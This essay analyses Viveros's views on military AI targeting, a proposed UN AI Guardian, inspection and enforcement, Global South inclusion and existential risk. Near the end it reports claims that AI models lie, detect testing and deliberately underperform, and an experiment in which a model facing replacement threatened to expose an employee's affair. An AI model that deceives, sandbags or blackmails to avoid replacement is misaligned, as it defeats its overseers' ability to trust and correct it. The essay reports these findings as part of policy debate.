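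Journalists have published one direct comparison of soldiers and AI. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84% of the time. Maven, the American military's AI targeting system, did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The drop in snow is an example of the brittleness Viveros describes. Image recognition has improved since then, so the gap may have closed. Manson also reported that one targeting officer could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes.

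An AI system with a lower error rate than people could still cause more wrongful deaths. In the invented example, suppose that analysts without AI would have made 500 recommendations in the same period and got 10% of them wrong, so they would have listed 50 people by mistake. The AI system halves the error rate but makes twenty times as many recommendations, so it lists 500 people by mistake. Viveros writes that thousands of civilians would be at risk even with a low margin of error. A defender of the system could answer that the army also finds far more real fighters and might win the war sooner. Humanitarian law does not settle this disagreement, because proportionality applies to each attack and sets no limit on total civilian harm.

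Someone might oppose these systems even if they saved lives. At the Carnegie Council event, Michael Breen of the AI company Anthropic, speaking for himself, separated whether military AI reduces civilian casualties from whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person. Viveros replied that decisions of life and death are a red line for her. That principle covers autonomous weapons more clearly than decision support systems, where an officer officially makes the decision. To apply it to decision support systems, she has to show that the officer's approval is often a formality, which depends on how armies use the software.

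### Gaza and Ukraine

The most detailed public account concerns Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to these sources, the army began to rely on the list after checking a sample and finding that about 10% of the people in the sample were wrongly marked. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The sources said that officers then often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

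The Israeli army denied this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot check either account against the army's records. The officers' account closely matches what Viveros fears, including the token human check. But they also said that commanders had allowed strikes to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Because people set that limit, even a perfectly accurate list would not have protected the families of the men on it.

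On the Carnegie Council panel, Viveros said that armies were using such systems in a "very well-documented context" with very bad consequences. She did not name the place but probably meant Gaza. There is strong evidence that armies use these systems, and GC REAIM reports wide use in both Gaza and the war in Ukraine. We have much weaker evidence of how many deaths the systems caused, because nobody has shown how the same army would have chosen its targets without them. Wide use makes the problem urgent, but it does not prove that these systems are more dangerous than autonomous weapons.

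In Ukraine, commercial drones with AI identify enemy positions and work out their coordinates, according to the commission. Alex Karp, chief executive of the American software company Palantir, said in 2023 that his company was responsible for most of Ukraine's targeting, but he was promoting his own product and independent figures are lacking. Much of this work involves tanks, guns and positions near the front, where a false match may waste a shell on an empty field. When software wrongly identifies someone as a suspected militant, the error can kill a civilian at home. Viveros's case is therefore much stronger against software that recommends people as targets than against software that recommends military equipment.

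### The Red Cross and the military AI commission

The ICRC holds that AI may support the people who make these decisions but must not replace their judgement. Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl defended this position on the same blog six days before Viveros's article appeared. Viveros's conclusion is closer to this view than her opening suggests. She makes effective human judgement a "hard requirement" before and throughout any military operation, which would permit a system that met the requirement. But she also writes that preserving such judgement is currently very difficult, "if not unattainable", and if it is unattainable, her requirement rules out these systems for now.

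The commission drew a milder conclusion in September 2025. Viveros and Horowitz were two of the five members of its drafting committee, but the chair and all the commissioners share responsibility for the text, so it cannot be taken as her personal view. The commission shares many of her concerns, including automation bias, poor data and the risk that people become "rubber stampers", and it considers weapons reviews potentially insufficient on their own. But it does not ask armies to stop using AI to recommend targets. It wants states to make a binding agreement that reserves only one decision for humans, the authorisation of nuclear weapons.

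For other uses, the commission recommends that armies train their staff to recognise bias, have people make proportionality assessments, and test AI as thoroughly as other systems on which lives depend. It also describes designs that would help an officer disagree with the software. One presents evidence against the system's recommendation, and another flags morally difficult choices and leaves them to a person. These designs could make a careful review more effective, but they would do little for an officer with 20 seconds per target. The commission sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of targets per officer, although either limit would address Viveros's main objection directly.

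The commission recommends that armies keep audit trails that record, among other things, the points at which people intervened. Such records could show how long officers spent on each recommendation, how often they rejected one and how often they were right to do so. Viveros needs that evidence to support her argument, and the armies need it for their defence, but the commission accepts that military systems may have to remain classified.

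## A UN body with enforcement powers, and the place of the Global South

Armies that refuse to publish records of their AI systems could still show those records to international inspectors, as many states already let inspectors into their nuclear and chemical plants. Viveros argued for such inspections, and for her AI Guardian, in *Why Should the UN “Govern AI for Humanity”*, a November 2024 article for Opinio Juris.

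### The argument for an AI Guardian

Viveros starts from AI's dual use, meaning that the same AI can serve civilian and military purposes. Most AI rules leave out military uses, partly because some governments regard security as a national matter. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Viveros considers the separation between civilian and military AI illusory. Armies can adapt civilian models, and so can criminals and terrorists, because anyone can download open-source ones.

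Two of the bodies she takes as models separate civilian from military uses. The treaty behind the International Civil Aviation Organization covers only civil aircraft, and the main safety convention of the International Maritime Organization exempts warships. These exemptions work because inspectors can tell an airliner from a fighter jet. It is much harder to tell whether a general-purpose AI model is civilian or military. Dual use is therefore a good reason to test such models and control access to them, whoever the customer is. But a government can still regulate particular uses separately. For example, it can require hospitals to check diagnostic software on their own patients without first agreeing on rules for missiles.

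Viveros argues that existing initiatives are too fragmented and weak. She lists more than a dozen, from the G7 to the African Union, and finds that they overlap, contradict each other and leave gaps. Most are voluntary, so in practice companies regulate themselves. Sequera Buzarquis, writing for the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, makes the same complaint in *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*. Two items on Viveros's list are binding, the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but the convention doesn't cover national defence either.

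Viveros turns to the UN because its 193 members include almost every country and its Charter makes peace its first purpose. Wide membership would give the rules legitimacy but also make them harder to agree on. A General Assembly majority cannot bind the states it outvotes, and a treaty binds only the states that join.

The Guardian would help states agree on common norms, monitor and verify compliance, and enforce the rules. It would also collect incident reports, watch for early warning signs and coordinate emergency responses. Viveros wants the rules to cover governments and companies, provide remedies for victims, and include trade controls that stop anyone from acquiring unsafe models. She would borrow from five existing bodies.

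| Existing body | What Viveros would borrow | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Ways to build agreement on the technology and its effects | Scientists assess published research, and governments approve the summaries |
| Civil aviation and maritime organisations | Common norms and standards | States apply the standards and can turn away unsafe aircraft or detain unsafe ships |
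| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Ways to limit dangers without blocking progress | Inspectors check nuclear material, and the agency can report violations to the Security Council |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | The same | Inspectors check weapons stocks and chemical plants, and members can suspend a violator's rights |

None of the five can force a government to comply. The UN's new scientific panel already does for civilian AI roughly what the climate panel does for climate change, so the parts of the Guardian that don't exist yet are the ones states will find hardest to accept.

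### What the Advisory Body said

The Advisory Body left open the possibility of an international AI agency, though it did not recommend one "currently". In its final report for the UN, it wrote that AI might eventually require stronger functions, including monitoring, verification, enforcement, remedies for harm and emergency responses. Viveros ends her article with almost the same list but demands those functions now. She could sign the report and still want more, because the Advisory Body did not expect any member to endorse every point.

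The Advisory Body was wary of how hard it is to build large institutions and focused on what states could achieve within a year. People it consulted also said that treaty obligations would have to come before any body to enforce them, and that nobody had yet made the case for such enforcement. The Advisory Body suggested thresholds for reconsidering: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence".

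It also warned that a response might come too late if states waited for a threat to emerge. This supports Viveros, because institutions take years to build. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in December 1953, but the IAEA did not come into being until July 1957.

Interest in the subject has grown since 2024. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), 128 delegations raised AI in that year's debate, up from five delegations four years earlier. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* that President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, though a government can support a convention without accepting inspections.

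### Inspecting software

An IAEA inspector can weigh a plant's uranium and compare it with the records to check whether any is missing. Someone who steals an AI model takes a copy, so nothing goes missing. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about one terabyte if each is stored in one byte, so it fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Weapons are even harder to check. A drone could pass an inspection because it waits for human approval before attacking, then attack without approval after a software update. The Advisory Body also thought AI weapons would be hard to check because, unlike the weapons the IAEA deals with, they may be neither expensive to build nor difficult to hide.

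Computing power is easier to inspect. Developers train the most advanced models in huge data centres. US and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, according to a joint statement by two civil society coalitions quoted in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. Inspectors could count the chips at these sites and check what the owners were training. But they would miss a small image-recognition program on a cheap chip, which may be all an autonomous drone needs. A Guardian could therefore monitor the largest AI models much better than the weapons that worry Viveros most. For weapons, it might have to investigate attacks afterwards, using records of human approval that states would have to keep and hand over.

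### Who would enforce the rules

A treaty could let the Guardian inspect, but under the UN Charter only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every member. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them. These five would have to accept enforcement against themselves and their allies, and experience with chemical weapons suggests they would not. In 2017 a joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW found that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin in Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the extension of the inquiry's mandate. The OPCW's members were able to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021 without the Council's consent, but this was a mild penalty.

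The nuclear model has another disadvantage for Viveros. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections in states without nuclear weapons but not in the five recognised nuclear powers. A similar AI treaty might send inspectors to Mexico and Kenya but not to the United States or China. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because it imposes the same duties on every party, and both the United States and Russia destroyed their declared stockpiles under it. But their armed forces had little further use for those weapons, whereas both countries expect military AI to give them an advantage.

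In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

Some enforcement could work without the Council. The Advisory Body pointed out that countries enforce aviation standards by restricting access to their markets. Governments could likewise keep out AI models that fail agreed tests. This would give companies a reason to comply, but not armies that build their own weapons, since they would not need market access.

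In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), who were both involved in the Advisory Body, propose a more modest international AI agency. It would support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, collect evidence and help governments build expertise, but it would not license every model. A coalition of willing states could start it without the United States or China, which they say should not be able to block the process. States could set up such an agency much sooner than a Guardian, but it would lack the universal membership and enforcement powers that Viveros considers essential, and none of the tasks they list concerns weapons.

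### Red lines in law and in software

Viveros wants to extend the two-tier approach from autonomous weapons to AI in general. At Carnegie Council in November 2025, she said her red line on life-and-death decisions also applies to policing, border control, the withdrawal of life support and death sentences.

She called this position on life and death "the consensus as it stands right now". The Advisory Body shares her view on weapons. It wrote that nobody should automate decisions to kill, considered red lines against AI that selects and engages targets autonomously essential, and urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026. But the Geneva talks have not produced a ban, because governments do not agree.

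Viveros also wants a technical red line, a safeguard inside every AI system that prevents it from making life-and-death decisions in any setting. The first difficulty is defining those decisions. An automatic defibrillator analyses a patient's heartbeat and gives a shock without human approval, which is a life-and-death decision few people would want to ban. Viveros presumably means decisions to kill someone or let them die.

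Even with a better definition, developers could not build the ban into every program. The same software, unchanged, can identify lorries for a car park or for a missile. The safeguard would have to be in the weapon, such as a lock that stops it from firing until an operator sends a code. American nuclear weapons have had such locks since the 1960s, but they work because the government that owns the weapons wants them. An army that wanted an autonomous weapon would leave the lock out. Technical safeguards are more useful against accidents and unauthorised users than against a government that has decided to break the ban.

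Companies can also impose limits on military AI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the US Department of War in a dispute over the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. CSET's *Can the Military Prevent AI From Going Full Terminator?* (2026) also describes the dispute. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Max Tegmark praised the refusal but argued that people's safety should not depend on "a company's internal policy" and called for laws. The case supports Viveros's view that voluntary commitments are inadequate, because a company can change its policy or lose the army's business to another supplier.

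### Countries without a say

Viveros argues that rich countries write the rules for AI without the Global South. The Advisory Body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118 countries, or 61% of the UN's members, were party to none. Most of the 118 are in the Global South. This count somewhat overstates their exclusion, because it includes groups such as the G7, which few countries can join, and omits UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which states worldwide adopted. The UN's new panel and dialogue should give developing countries a stronger voice, according to UN News (2026).

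In *The prerequisite for AI global governance*, Viveros calls inclusion a moral necessity and also a functional one, because developers can move to whichever country has the weakest rules. Membership alone would not prevent this. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that inclusion depends more on "capability provision" than on representation, since a government that cannot evaluate a model can do little with the right to regulate it.

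Viveros also told Carnegie Council in June 2025 that training data represent the Global South's languages and cultures poorly, which makes bias worse. Translation errors can have serious consequences. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

She also warned that the rush for minerals causes armed conflict and spoke of "blood chips", by analogy with blood diamonds. There is good evidence that minerals fund war in eastern Congo, where UN experts reported that the M23 rebels earned about $800,000 a month by taxing coltan from the Rubaya mines. Manufacturers use tantalum from coltan in computers, but also in phones and other devices, so AI accounts for only part of the demand. The fighting also began long before the AI boom.

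Her figures are roughly right. She said that the Global South has more than 6 billion people, over 80% of humanity, although later in the interview she said "6 million", an obvious slip. Her figure of 2.6 billion people without a steady internet connection matches the International Telecommunication Union's 2024 estimate of the number of people offline. The union has since put the number at 2.2 billion for 2025. Its estimates leave out people with slow or unreliable connections, whom her wording includes. She also said that 750 million people, or 10% of humanity, have no electricity. The International Energy Agency gave that number for 2023, but it is closer to 9% of humanity, and the World Bank and its partners counted 666 million for the same year.

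### Her platform

Viveros's own remedy is the Global South Synergies and Resilience Platform, a free network run by her HumAIne Foundation. It connects students, researchers and entrepreneurs so that people in one country can reuse what others have built without waiting for governments. She told Ula Rutkowska of Apolitical in 2025 that 60% of everything the foundation does should benefit women.

Viveros gave no figures for members, projects or results in either interview, so the interviews are not evidence that the platform works. Better evidence would be a list of tools that communities in a second country had adopted and still used a year later. The idea could work for people who already have a computer and an internet connection, since copying a good crop-disease app costs little. But people without internet access cannot join, and volunteers cannot build the power lines that are missing.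 Viveros said that the capacity, the will and the technology are already there, which is hard to reconcile with her account of missing electricity and computing power. The Advisory Body estimated that closing the worst gaps in AI capacity would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year.

### Does the Global South have one interest?

Viveros wants the Global South to see itself as having one identity and to push back against the dominant AI powers, which her interviewer had named as the United States and China. But her figure of more than 6 billion people in the Global South includes China's 1.4 billion, which makes China both a member of the group and one of the powers it is supposed to resist. Without China, the group would have between 5 and 5.5 billion people.

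Developing countries do share some economic interests. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) and warns of dependence on foreign technology. In an October 2026 South Centre brief, Danish finds that governments in the Global South are more optimistic about AI than those in the North and want easier access to it. Viveros said in November 2025 that only the Global North was reaping AI's potential benefits, a bleaker view than many of these governments take.

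Military AI divides the countries of the Global South. Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013, while its rival India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject ten years later. Mali, whose army uses Turkish drones against insurgents, also voted against it. Mexico faces no comparable threat from another army and has less to lose from a ban.

The Guardian could divide the South. Viveros wants trade controls on unsafe models, but these might mainly keep advanced AI away from poorer countries. At the UN in September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Viveros would need to give these countries a real say in which models count as unsafe.

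### Present harms and existential risk

In the 2024 article Viveros warned that AI could escape human control as it became more autonomous, and that its flaws could lead to "catastrophic and existential risks for humanity". In June 2025 she wanted to "focus on the problems of today today", and said that people were promising apocalypse to fuel the arms race and get resources for it. That November she again put everyday risks such as weaponisation and disinformation ahead of existential ones, calling AI "just a tool" and saying that "we are still in charge".

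These statements are partly compatible. Someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still want to spend money on electricity first. Calling AI a tool also fits her legal work, in which she insists that people must answer for what machines do. But in November 2025 she denied that human agency is in danger. This contradicts her 2024 warning and much of her work on military AI, in which she describes operators losing control of swarms and officers approving whatever the software recommends.

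Her fellow panellists were less confident about control. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council said AI models can lie, recognise when someone is testing them and deliberately perform badly. She also mentioned blackmail. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, a model that learned it was about to be replaced threatened to reveal an employee's affair. Michael Breen of Anthropic said people could be seduced into surrendering their agency completely.

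Putting present harms first also weakens the case for a Guardian. National laws can deal with much of AI's bias and disinformation, but no country could contain a runaway system alone, which is why the Advisory Body's thresholds for a new agency include loss of control. Viveros can still point to weapons and terrorism as present dangers that cross borders.

Her claim about the arms race has some support. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists use a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks as a pretext to discard established safety thresholds. A company can warn that dangerous AI is coming and use that to justify building it first. But not everyone who gives such warnings has this motive. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, puts the odds of human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026). In July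 2026, more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, diplomats and others signed the Rome Declaration, which asked for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, according to Common Dreams.

People who worry about extinction can also answer Viveros by appealing to her own concern for the Global South, where more than four in five victims would live if AI killed everyone. Even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 82 million lives worldwide. Viveros could reply that the 1% is a guess, whereas people are certainly dying of poverty now. But uncertainty about the odds is a poor reason to delay, because states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty, and rules for more powerful AI could take as long.

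Poorer countries can also help address the problem, rather than leaving it to the United States and China. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that countries such as India, and coalitions of Southern states, could have considerable influence on rules against catastrophic AI risk. Some of those rules would also help with present harms. For example, a duty to report serious incidents, which Viveros wants the Guardian to oversee, could reveal both a faulty targeting system and the first signs that developers cannot control an AI system.
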